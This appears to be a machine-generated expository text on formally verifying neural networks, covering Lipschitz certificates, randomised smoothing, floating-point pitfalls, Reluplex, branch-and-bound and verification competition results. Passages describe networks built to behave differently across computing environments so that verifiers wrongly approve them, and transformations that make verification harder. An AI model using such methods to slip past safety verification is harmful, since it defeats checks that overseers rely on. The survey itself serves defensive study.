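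A month later, Google's AI system Cogentic proved that a factoring method that makes random choices belongs to the same general class as the number field sieve. Yang (2026), in the Chinese news report *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文*, explains that the randomized method's formula has a constant of 105, compared with about 1.92 for the practical method, so it offers no speed-up on real computers. With 105 in the formula above, factoring a 2,048-bit number would take about 10^1921 steps, far more than trial division.

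Published results may no longer show how hard it is to find the two primes. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected systems, and said that the findings were not an immediate threat to the public. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects differing guesses from the days before the announcement. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the weaknesses affect anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves, another common basis for encryption. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda thought that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably affected and that RSA might still serve as a stopgap. If Prince's assumption is right,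 finding the two primes could take far fewer than 10^35 steps, even though there are still 10^308 candidate divisors.

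## Continuous inputs, where counting no longer measures difficulty

In the factoring example, the number of candidates greatly overstated the difficulty of the search. With continuous inputs, the number of candidates doesn't indicate difficulty at all. The interval from 0 to 1 contains infinitely many points, and Georg Cantor proved that no list, even an infinite one, can include them all. Even a trivial claim about every point in the interval therefore covers more than 10^93 inputs. For example, 2x + 1 is positive for every x from 0 to 1, because x is at least 0 and so 2x + 1 is at least 1.

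The fraction of a continuous domain that has been tested is equally uninformative, because it stays at zero after any finite number of tests. A single point has no length, so even 10^93 tested points have a total length of zero.

### How far one test reaches

A tester can extend a result to nearby points only with a bound on how fast the function can change. A Lipschitz constant L is such a bound, which means that moving the input by a distance s changes the output by at most Ls. Suppose any output above zero is safe, and a test gives the output m. The output cannot fall to zero until the input has moved by at least m/L, so every point closer than that is safe too. For 2x + 1, L is 2. A test at x = 0.5 gives 2, so every point within a distance of 1 is safe, and this single test covers the whole interval.

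A larger domain may need many tests, which can be counted using its covering number, the smallest number of balls of radius r that together cover it. If the domain is a cube with d inputs, each ranging from 0 to 1, and distance is the largest change in any one input (the maximum norm), then a ball of radius r is a cube with sides of 2r. Each ball fills at most (2r)^d of the domain's volume, so a tester needs at least (1/(2r))^d of them. Exactly that many are enough when 1/(2r) is a whole number.

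Five inputs and a radius of 0.01 require 50^5, or about 3 × 10^8, tests. One processor core could run Jia and Rinard's larger collision-avoidance network that many times in about five minutes. With a radius of 0.05, d inputs require 10^d tests, which exceeds Bremermann's limit at 94 inputs.

By the adversary argument, a tester who knows only L cannot do better. If every test gives the output m but some point z lies farther than m/L from every tested point, the function could still fall below zero at z without changing faster than L allows.

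A tester who knows more than L may not need the covering. For example, suppose a network with 94 inputs computes 0.05 + max(0, x1 − 2). Its Lipschitz constant is 1 and its output is 0.05 everywhere in the cube, so each test covers a radius of 0.05 and a tester who knows only L needs 10^94 tests. A tester who reads the formula can see that the output is always at least 0.05, because the ReLU is never negative.

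### Searching a grid

Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, tried to search continuous regions exhaustively without a Lipschitz constant. Their tool, DLV, starts with an image and a region around it in which a person would see the same object. It moves through the region in discrete steps and checks whether the network's classification changes. It can also step through the values in a hidden layer instead of the pixels.

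The search is certain to find a misclassification if one exists, provided the steps cover the whole region and each step is "minimal". A step is minimal if no point between its two ends has a class different from both, so checking the ends is enough. Huang and colleagues write that computing minimal steps is not practical. For images, a tester can use steps of one brightness level, since there are no images in between, but then there are again 10^3780 images to check for a small colour image.

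Their smallest experiment shows why the condition matters. The network had two inputs and classified points as above or below a curve. The region around one point contained both classes, but all nine points that DLV checked in the input layer had the same class. DLV found the other class only when it repeated the search in the first hidden layer.

On larger networks, DLV searched only some of the dimensions. For a network that reads handwritten digits, it changed up to 40 of the 21,632 values in the first layer and reported that the answer was safe. For one street sign, it searched over 20,000 of the 3.2 million values in the second layer of a much larger network and reported no misclassification. It also replaced one enormous search with several smaller ones by dividing the dimensions into groups and assuming that the groups were independent. Such a search could miss a failure that requires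 changes in two groups at once, as in Bremermann's example of a point of stagnation.

### Certifying one image at a time

Lipschitz constants are most useful for showing that a classifier's answer is stable around a particular image. The classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. According to the theorem in Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, the answer cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

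(highest score − second-highest score)/(L√2).

The √2 is there because a change can lower the first score and raise the second at the same time. If L is 1 and the scores are 0.5 and 0.3, the safe radius is about 0.141. Researchers often use a radius of 36/255, which is also about 0.141.

On a scale where 1 is full brightness, a distance of 36/255 allows a change of 36 levels in a single value, or of one level in each of 1,296 values. There are more than 10^900 ways to choose 1,296 of the 3,072 values in a 32 × 32 colour image. Each choice gives a different image, so if L is known, one run of the network proves a claim that holds for every one of more than 10^900 images.

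A small L is hard to find. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid bound, but for ten layers with a constant of 2 each, that bound is 1,024, even if the true constant is much smaller. Designers therefore build networks in which no layer can increase distances, for example by using weight matrices that act like rotations, so the constant of the whole network is at most 1. Training also has to produce large gaps between the scores, or the safe radius will be close to zero.

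Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled this design up to two billion weights. One of their networks classified 92.7 percent of 32 × 32 images correctly. Its answer was both correct and provably stable within a distance of 36/255 for 81.7 percent of the images, and within 108/255 for 55.8 percent. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, their best network gave correct and provably stable answers for 41.2 percent at 36/255. A second network, trained for a radius of 1, reached 22.4 percent at that radius.

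These neighbourhoods are small. AutoAttack may change all 3,072 values by 8 levels, which moves an image 12 times as far as 36/255. Brau and colleagues also point out that a certificate shows only that an answer is stable. If the network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit, the certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake on nearby images.

The method does not carry over easily to chat models. In a transformer's attention layers, the input determines the weights that multiply it, so the layer's sensitivity increases without limit as its inputs grow. These layers have a Lipschitz constant only on a bounded domain, and it may be far too large to be useful. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the traditional design for images.

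### Making a network smooth by adding noise

Randomised smoothing works even if the tester knows nothing about the network's weights. It makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every brightness value, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer. This procedure defines a new classifier. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes a common addition: a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, removes most of the noise before classification.

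Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter showed in 2019 how far an image can move without changing the new classifier's answer. If the network gives the same answer on a fraction p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half, the new classifier's answer stays the same within a Euclidean distance of σΦ^−1(p). Here Φ^−1(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a fraction p of a normal distribution lies. When the image moves slightly, the new noisy copies mostly overlap with the old ones, so the fraction that get the original answer can fall only slowly. It falls fastest if the network gives a different answer everywhere beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of movement. That boundary is σΦ^−1(p) away, and the fraction drops to one half when the image reaches it.

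A tester can bound p by sampling. If 3,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, then by the rule of three p is above 0.999 with 95 percent confidence, and the radius is 3.09σ. With three million copies, the radius is 4.75σ. A finite number of black-box tests can therefore support a claim about every point in a ball. This does not contradict the adversary argument, because a single failing input has almost no effect on an average over noise. The added noise provides the smoothness, so the tester doesn't have to show that the network itself is smooth.

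The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and each answer requires many runs. More noise increases the radius but makes images harder to recognise. On handwritten digits, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports 92.0 percent certified accuracy at a radius of 1.25, up from 89.8 percent for the best earlier method.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much larger gains on 32 × 32 colour images with a different measure of distance, the sum of all the changes. At a distance of 3, its certified accuracy is 81.0 percent, compared with 29.2 percent for the best earlier method it lists. The method calculates the effect of the noise from a linear approximation of the network near each image, so these figures are strict guarantees only if the approximation's error is also bounded.

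Large images are a problem for Gaussian smoothing if an attacker can change every value a little. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and changing each by 8 levels moves the image a distance of 12.2. To certify that distance with three million samples, σ would have to be about 2.6, more than twice the range from black to white, and noise that strong would leave little of the image to recognise.

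### Rare failures close to almost every input

In high dimensions, a network can fail very rarely and still have a failure close to almost every input. Suppose the inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, and the network fails on one millionth of the sphere's surface. The squares of a point's d coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√d. For large d, each coordinate of a random point follows almost exactly a normal distribution with that standard deviation.

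Now suppose the failures form a cap around the north pole. A cap with one millionth of the surface contains the points whose height above the equator is more than 4.75/√d. Its edge is about 4.75/√d from the equator, so every point in the northern hemisphere is within about that distance of a failure. This distance is 0.21 in 500 dimensions and 0.012 in 150,528 dimensions, while two random points on the sphere are typically about 1.41 apart.

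Failures arranged in any other way are at least as close to half of the points. Paul Lévy's isoperimetric inequality shows that a cap has the fewest points within any given distance of it among all sets that cover the same share of the surface. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure.

The effect persists even when failures are too rare to find by sampling. If the network fails on only 10^−93 of the surface, a tester would need around 10^93 random tests to expect one failure. Yet in 150,528 dimensions, at least half of all points would still lie within about 0.053 of a failure. For most points to be more than 0.1 away from any failure, the failure rate must be below about 10^−330. Bremermann's limit rules out enough random tests to establish such a rate, so a claim of this kind needs a proof based on structure, such as a Lipschitz constant.

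Justin Gilmer and colleagues made this argument about neural networks in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018). They trained networks to distinguish two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. One network made no errors on millions of random points, but a directed search found errors close to typical points. In the same year, Ali Shafahi and colleagues proved in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* that the same geometry applies to images for some distributions.

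Later work has narrowed the conclusion. The calculation assumes inputs are spread evenly over the sphere, but natural images are not spread evenly over all possible images. In 2019, Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues estimated the effect from two standard image sets and found that concentration explained only a small part of the networks' vulnerability. In 2023, Ambar Pal, Jeremias Sulam and René Vidal proved that robust classifiers exist when the images of each class occupy a small enough part of the space. The geometry also does not apply to a network that never fails. Hu and colleagues' certificates prove that many real images have no failure nearby.

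### Whether natural images are easier to cover

Most combinations of pixel values look like static. Natural images vary in far fewer ways, such as the angle of the light or the position of an object. The intrinsic dimension of a set of images is the number of independent ways in which they can vary. Phillip Pope and colleagues estimated in 2021 that ImageNet's intrinsic dimension is between about 26 and 43, although each image has 150,528 values.

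If a set with this dimension could be covered like a cube with sides of 1, covering it with balls of radius 0.05 would take between 10^26 and 10^43 tests. This is well below Bremermann's limit, but more than the world's AI chips could do in a year. A finer covering would also include images close to natural ones. If every natural image is within 0.025 of a test point, the safe ball of radius 0.05 around that point also contains everything within 0.025 of the image. This covering takes at most 20^43, or about 10^56, tests.

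This could in principle support claims about what a camera will record, or about small changes to those pictures. The claims would not extend to an attacker who uploads static, a synthetic pattern or any other image far from the natural ones. Even natural images present two obstacles. Estimating the dimension from distances between sample images doesn't show where to place the test points. And a classifier's two highest scores have to be equal somewhere between a clear cat and a clear dog. The safe radius shrinks to zero there, so no finite covering can include those points. Covering works better for a property that holds with some margin everywhere.

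### Finite numbers and harder proofs

No deployed network receives a continuous input. A computer stores each number with a fixed number of bits, and only about 1.07 billion of the standard 32-bit floating-point numbers lie between 0 and 1. A tester could check 2x + 1 on all of them within minutes, but could not do the same for a function of several such numbers.

A finite domain often makes proofs harder. With exact arithmetic, a ReLU has two straight pieces, and verifiers can use linear programming, a fast method for solving linear constraints. Rounding turns the sloping piece into a staircase. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, note that the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of bits, which makes linear programming extremely inefficient. They studied quantised networks, which use only a few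 bits per number to save computation.

They also proved that a version of the problem is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. The same question for exact arithmetic is in NP, and computer scientists generally believe that PSPACE contains problems harder than any in NP. The result therefore seemed to show that rounding itself makes verification harder.

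Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) corrected this interpretation in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*. The difficulty depends on how the tester states the requirement and the number of bits. Linear requirements compare weighted sums of inputs or outputs with fixed limits, while bit-level requirements can refer to individual bits of each number.

| Arithmetic | Linear requirements | Bit-level requirements |
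|---|---|---|
| Exact fractions | NP-complete | (not classified) |
| Network already rounded to a given width | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Fixed-point, with the width as part of the problem | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Floating-point, with the width as part of the problem | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard |

The harder cases depend on writing the bit length of the network's values as a number. The number 1,000,000 has only seven digits, but it can specify a network whose values are a million bits long, so a counterexample can be exponentially longer than the description of the problem. In the proof by Henzinger and colleagues, a single value is long enough to hold the complete truth table of a logical formula. Real chips use values of 8, 16 or 32 bits, so a counterexample is short and a computer can check it quickly.

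Finite precision makes an otherwise unsolvable problem solvable for some graph neural networks, which take a set of connected objects as input, such as the atoms in a molecule. According to *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks* (2025), no program can decide in every case whether a ReLU graph neural network accepts at least one undirected graph, meaning a graph whose connections have no direction. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (2025) proves that the problem is hard but decidable for quantised networks, whose numbers have finite precision.

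Problems in the same complexity class can still differ greatly in difficulty in practice. Henzinger and colleagues tested a 6-bit network with 52,650 weights that reads handwritten digits. Their improved method settled all 99 cases at the smallest of four attack radii but only 54 of 97 at the largest. The best earlier method had settled 92 at the smallest radius and 1 at the largest.

### Proofs that fail after rounding

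Most verifiers avoid this difficulty by reasoning about exact arithmetic, but rounding can make their conclusions false. For example, some networks replace the ReLU with SoftSign, the function x/(1 + |x|), which in exact arithmetic never decreases as x increases. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that SoftSign sometimes decreases when computed with 32-bit arithmetic.

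Lipschitz certificates have the same weakness. In floating-point arithmetic, two inputs as close as the number format allows can still round to outputs a fixed distance apart, so a network has no useful Lipschitz constant. L usually overestimates how fast the scores change, which gives a certificate some slack that might absorb the rounding errors. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether it does on a certifier that other researchers had formally proved correct for exact arithmetic.

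For three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found pairs of inputs that refuted certificates, but only at radii between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6. At radii used in practice, a search around the certified test images found no failures. The results were worse when an adversary chose the weights to enlarge the rounding errors. One altered digit classifier was still 98.33 percent accurate, and the certifier approved 9,549 of its 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, the search found a nearby image that the network classified differently. For an altered classifier of colour images, the search refuted 370 of the certificates, or 7.9 percent.

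The remedy is to calculate separately how far rounding can move the scores anywhere in the ball, and to require a gap large enough to cover that too. For the unaltered digit classifier, this lowers the share of certified images only from 95.74 to 95.50 percent. For the colour images, the share falls from 46.12 to 18.90 percent, but measuring the actual rounding errors by comparison with a higher-precision run raises it to 32.95 percent.

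The order of operations also matters. In arithmetic that keeps three significant digits, 1000 + 4 − 1000 gives 0 when worked from left to right, because 1004 rounds to 1000, but it gives 4 if the subtraction comes first. Parallel chips may add numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and the number of requests in a batch. The same network can therefore compute slightly different functions on different machines.

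In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that a verifier can be right about a network computed in exact arithmetic and wrong about the same network once deployed. They built networks that behave normally in some computing environments and badly in others, and tested eight well-known verifiers on them. Each verifier approved at least one network it should have rejected. A verifier that allowed for every possible order of operations would avoid this error, but Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is itself NP-hard.

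They recommend fixing the order of operations and the precision so that a verifier can follow the same calculation as the deployed network. Jia and Rinard's exhaustive test also avoids the problem if it runs on the aircraft's own hardware and software, but a tester has to repeat it whenever either changes.

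## Proving a property over regions of inputs

If a tester fixes which ReLUs in a network are on (passing on their value) and which are off (outputting zero), every output of the network becomes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Each combination of on and off ReLUs is called an activation pattern. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2^n patterns, even if its inputs are continuous, so a tester can check a finite list of patterns instead of infinitely many inputs.

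One calculation checks all the inputs that produce the same pattern of on and off ReLUs. A ReLU is on when it receives a positive value and off when it receives a negative one, so these inputs satisfy a list of linear inequalities. The tester adds inequalities that describe the region of interest and the failure. Linear programming then either finds a failing input that satisfies the whole list or proves that none exists.

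Suppose the tester wants to prove that f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is at most 1 for every x from −1 to 1. Each ReLU receives a value between −1 and 1, so it outputs something between 0 and 1. Adding the two maxima proves only that f is at most 2. This bound is loose because no single x makes both ReLUs output 1; one needs x = 1 and the other x = −1. Splitting the inputs by which ReLUs are on proves the bound of 1. The function equals x when only the first is on, −x when only the second is on, and 0 when x = 0, and each of these values is at most 1.

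In larger networks, most patterns never occur. In a network with five inputs, each ReLU in the first layer switches along a flat boundary in the five-dimensional input space, and 50 such boundaries cut the space into at most 2.4 million pieces. Each further layer of 50 ReLUs can cut every piece into at most 2.4 million again. Six layers therefore produce at most about 2 × 10^38 linear pieces, far fewer than the 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) patterns of 300 ReLUs. That is still far too many to solve a linear program for each piece.

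### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

The 45 prototype networks for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu each have five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Katz and colleagues verified properties of them in 2017 with Reluplex. Splitting on every ReLU in advance would have required solving 2^300 linear programs, which is also the number of possible settings of the 300 yes-or-no variables in Bremermann's example. Each program takes far more than 500 bits of processing, which is enough to put the total above his limit.

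General-purpose solvers did badly on these networks. Katz and colleagues ran five of them on eight simple problems about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours. The best solved three, each in about a second, but according to its logs, it ran out of time whenever it had to split a problem into cases. Reluplex solved all eight, each in 93 seconds or less.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable and repairs violated constraints one at a time. Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU function.

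Suppose we want to know whether f can reach 0.5 for some x between 0 and 1, and all trial values start at 0. Reluplex raises the output of f to 0.5, and then raises the first ReLU's output to 0.5 to match. That ReLU's input is still 0, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5 too. This input must equal x, so x becomes 0.5. The second ReLU now receives −0.5 and correctly outputs 0. Every constraint holds, so f reaches 0.5 at x = 0.5, and Reluplex found this without having to split.

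After repairing the same ReLU five times, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with the ReLU on and one with it off. It also keeps tightening the range of each variable. If a ReLU receives 2a − b, with a between 3 and 4 and b between 0 and 5, its input is at least 1, so it must be on and needs no split. If a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, the current assumptions are contradictory and Reluplex abandons the case. It can also undo several splits at once. If it finds a contradiction after eight splits but the fifth had already caused it, it can skip the alternatives for the last three.

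| Property | Result | Splits in total |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved on 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 1,522,384 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | Proved on 1 network, false on 35 | 372,903 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (first version) | Proved on 42 networks | 52,080 |
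| The same (second version) | Proved on 42 networks | 23,940 |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | Timed out on 1 network | (no figure) |
| With a large vertical separation and "weak left" as the previous advice, the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False on 1 network | 116,697 |

The counterexample to the last property was an input for which the network's output differed from that of the table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already revealed the discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

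The 41 proofs of the first property took about 37,000 splits each, far fewer than 2^300, partly because a contradiction removes many patterns at once. If Reluplex finds one after 50 splits, it rules out all 2^250 patterns that share those 50 settings. For the first property, the deepest chain of splits averaged 47. Tightening the ranges also settles many ReLUs without a split. Katz and colleagues often saw that splitting on about 10 percent of the ReLUs fixed all the others.

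Proof time also depends on the size of the region, because fewer ReLUs switch within a small one. Katz and colleagues also checked whether the advice stays the same when all five inputs change slightly. Around one of their test points, the proof took six seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and four hours for changes of up to 0.1. They attribute the timeout on the strong-turn property partly to its large input region.

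### Bound propagation and branch-and-bound

Later verifiers calculate bounds for the whole region first and split it only when the bounds are too loose. The simplest bounds are intervals, as in the proof that f is at most 2. They are quick to compute, but they don't account for different neurons depending on the same inputs. *Theoretical Barriers in Neural Network Verification*, an online guide, gives the example of two neurons that both equal x. Their difference is always 0, but if x ranges from −1 to 1, interval arithmetic gives bounds of −2 and 2. In a deep network, such errors grow from layer to layer.

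Linear bound propagation keeps track of the dependence on x by enclosing each undecided ReLU between straight lines. If a ReLU receives a value z between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output is at most u(z − l)/(u − l), a line that meets the ReLU at both ends of the range. For the two ReLUs in f, these upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. Their sum is 1 because x cancels, which proves that f is at most 1 without any split.

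Bounding each ReLU with a line sometimes fails to prove a true property. The function g(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1/2) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1/2 at x = 1/2, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Suppose a tester wants to prove that g never exceeds 0.6 between −1 and 1. The first ReLU again lies below (x + 1)/2. The second has a minus sign, so the tester needs a line below it, and a(x − 1/2) works for any slope a from 0 to 1. With a slope of 0, the bound on g is 1. The best slope is 1/4, which gives a bound of 0.75, still too high to prove the property.

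Branch-and-bound resolves this by splitting on the first ReLU:

- If the first ReLU is off, x is at most 0. The second ReLU then receives at most −1/2, so it is off as well, and g is 0.
- If the first ReLU is on, it outputs exactly x. With a slope of 1/2 for the second ReLU, the bound on g is x − (x − 1/2), which is 1/2.

Both bounds are below 0.6, so the proof is finished. If either had been too high, the verifier would have split that case again. Once the splits fix every ReLU as active or inactive, the network is linear and linear programming gives an exact answer. Apart from rounding errors, branch-and-bound is therefore sound, and for ReLU networks it is also complete given enough time. Bound propagation without splits is sound too, but it fails to prove some true properties.

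### What verifiers could do in 2026

Verification tools are compared on standard problems in a yearly contest. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part and that every tool ran on hardware of equal cost, on 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 tools and 30 sets of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound, chooses the slopes of those bounds by gradient ascent and runs on a graphics chip. It found either a proof or a counterexample for 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

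The ACAS Xu networks are no longer very hard to verify. The 2026 contest included 186 problems about them, with a limit of 116 seconds each, and three tools settled them all. Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours for each of its 41 proofs of the first property. Splitting is still essential, since a deliberately simple entry that used linear bounds without splits proved only 54 of the 139 true properties.

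One entrant, SobolBox, treats the networks as black boxes. It samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports a property as true if the outputs it has found stay within the allowed range. On ACAS Xu it reported 115 properties as true and made no mistakes. But on a set of image generators, the organisers penalised 2 of its 21 answers as incorrect. Its developer describes verdicts reached this way as high-confidence but unsound.

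The following table gives the best result by any tool on some of the other problems.

| Task | Weights in the network | Inputs | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of simple controllers in every state | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Remaining lifetime of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| Generated images of a car at a given distance | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
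| Small photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

These scores do not measure how often verification succeeds in general, because the people who proposed the problems chose their difficulty. For the photographs, they left out every case that a basic version of linear bounds could prove.

Ladner and colleagues also report a larger test on networks trained to be easy to certify. One network classified 83.54 percent of 32 × 32 colour images correctly. For 66.04 percent of the images, α,β-CROWN proved that the answer was correct and stayed the same when every brightness value changed by up to 2 levels. Each proof covers up to 5^3072, or about 10^2147, images. The verifier reached its time limit of 1,000 seconds per image on 6.58 percent of the images, and on 14.33 percent for a wider version of the network.

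For a network trained to withstand changes of 8 levels, the share of provably correct and stable answers fell to 35.49 percent, mainly because the network misclassified many images or inputs close to them. Slow verification was a minor factor, as the verifier timed out on only 1.34 percent of the images.

Verifiers can contain bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The contest therefore includes problems whose answers the organisers already know, and they eventually want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. The runner-up, Vibecheck, is largely the work of an AI system. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code.

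### How far transformers can be verified

A transformer is not linear even when all its ReLUs are fixed, because its attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input. Verifiers must therefore bound these products too, and the bounds quickly become loose.

The transformers in the 2026 contest's image-recognition problems have only two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 weights. Their designers reduced the number of layers and attention heads to make verification feasible, and replaced one type of layer with another. The networks classify about 60 percent of 32 × 32 images correctly, and the task is to prove that a change of one brightness level does not alter the answer. A chat model with a trillion weights is more than 10 million times larger. In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues consider this mismatch the major problem of the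 field, since most research verifies networks simpler than the ones people use.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. Their main results concern the model's internal workings rather than its outputs. They examined two attention heads in the first layer that earlier researchers had assigned the same role, finding an earlier copy of a repeated word. A transformer converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Zhang and colleagues allowed every number in the embeddings to change by up to 0.0005. One head provably kept the same main target on all 60 test sentences, while the other provably did so on only one.

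For deeper layers, their certificates rely on a sampled estimate of the approximation error, multiplied by a safety factor, so they are not strict proofs. The regions are also tiny. Zhang and colleagues calculate that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 cover only 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest replacement token. A region this small contains infinitely many embeddings but only one actual sentence, so a proof about it covers no other prompt that a user could type.

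### The hardest networks

The general problem is NP-complete, so a method that succeeds on trained networks may not succeed on every network. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired gaps in Katz and colleagues' proof of NP-completeness. They also showed that the problem is still NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

The proof translates a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. For each input x, two ReLUs compute ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2), which reaches 1/2 only if x is 0 or 1. For each clause, one more ReLU outputs 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false.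 The network adds the values for the variables and subtracts the values for the clauses. With n variables, its output can reach n/2 only if the formula has a solution. A verifier that could quickly decide whether the output reaches n/2 could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

The other half of the proof uses activation patterns to show that the problem is in NP. If a counterexample exists, a single linear program can find it from its pattern in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange conclude that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs the network has, so the difficulty comes from the ReLUs.

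Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. The 2026 contest included networks altered by a tool called ReluSplitter, which makes a property harder to verify without changing any output. One way to do this is to take a ReLU that is always on, and so outputs its input z, and replace it with ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z) + c. This formula equals z for every constant c, but both of its ReLUs switch at z = c. If z can be larger or smaller than c, the verifier has two undecided ReLUs instead of none.

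### What changed when the Exponential Time Hypothesis fell

Even if P and NP are different, the NP-completeness of verification does not imply that it takes exponential time. *Theoretical Barriers in Neural Network Verification* asserts that any complete method must take exponential time in the worst case, but the worst case might take, for example, 2^√n steps, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than 2^n.

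Computer scientists used to close this gap with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation with a machine-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic (2026) published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The "o(n)" means that the exponent grows more slowly than n.

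The hypothesis that 3-SAT needs exponential time in the number of variables had implied that verification needs exponential time in the number of ReLUs. Sälzer and Lange's translation turns a formula with n variables and m clauses into a network with 2n + m ReLUs, and a standard result lets one assume that m is at most proportional to n. Because the hypothesis is false, this argument no longer shows that verification needs exponential time.

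However, the new algorithms do not necessarily make verification faster. The translation turns formulas into networks, so a fast method for 3-SAT directly settles only the networks that come from formulas. Applying it to a trained network requires translating the network into a formula, with variables for all the arithmetic as well as the ReLUs. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights. If each multiplication of two 32-bit numbers takes about 1,000 logic gates and each gate needs a variable, the formula has about 13 million variables. Even an algorithm that took 2^√n steps on a formula with n variables would then need about 2^3600 steps, far more than the 2^300 needed to try every activation pattern.

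The NP-completeness result is a theorem and did not depend on the hypothesis. Whether P equals NP was still open in early December 2026. The adversary argument against black-box testing is unaffected, because it is about the number of tests rather than the number of computing steps. But the main support for the claim that large networks are too hard to verify is now experience with existing verifiers, which improved greatly between 2017 and 2026.

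### Writing the property as a formula

Even a verifier with unlimited computing power needs a precise statement to prove. For the collision-avoidance networks, that statement is a list of inequalities. "No turn advisory here" means that "clear of conflict" scores lower than each of the other four advisories for every input in a certain box of distances, angles and speeds, because the system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

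It is easy to write the wrong formula even for such a simple system. The second property in the Reluplex experiment, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice when the intruder is distant and slow, was false for 35 networks. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, and the researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable, which meant the formula was too strict.

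Nobody has yet written a formula for "no harmful answer". A formula can specify that "Sure" is not the most likely first word of an answer, or that the answer does not contain a particular string. But a model can reword a nerve agent recipe, translate it or spread it over several messages, so banning particular strings would not exclude it. Dolcetti and colleagues note that the right properties are harder to identify and formalise for models that generate content than for models that classify it. Sälzer and Lange consider linear inequalities hardly expressive enough for the complex data used in typical applications.

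One workaround is to define a region through examples. The safeNLP problems in the 2026 contest use medical questions and questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. Their designers took a sentence, generated variants with the same meaning, converted each into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing all these points. The verifier has to prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same, correct label.

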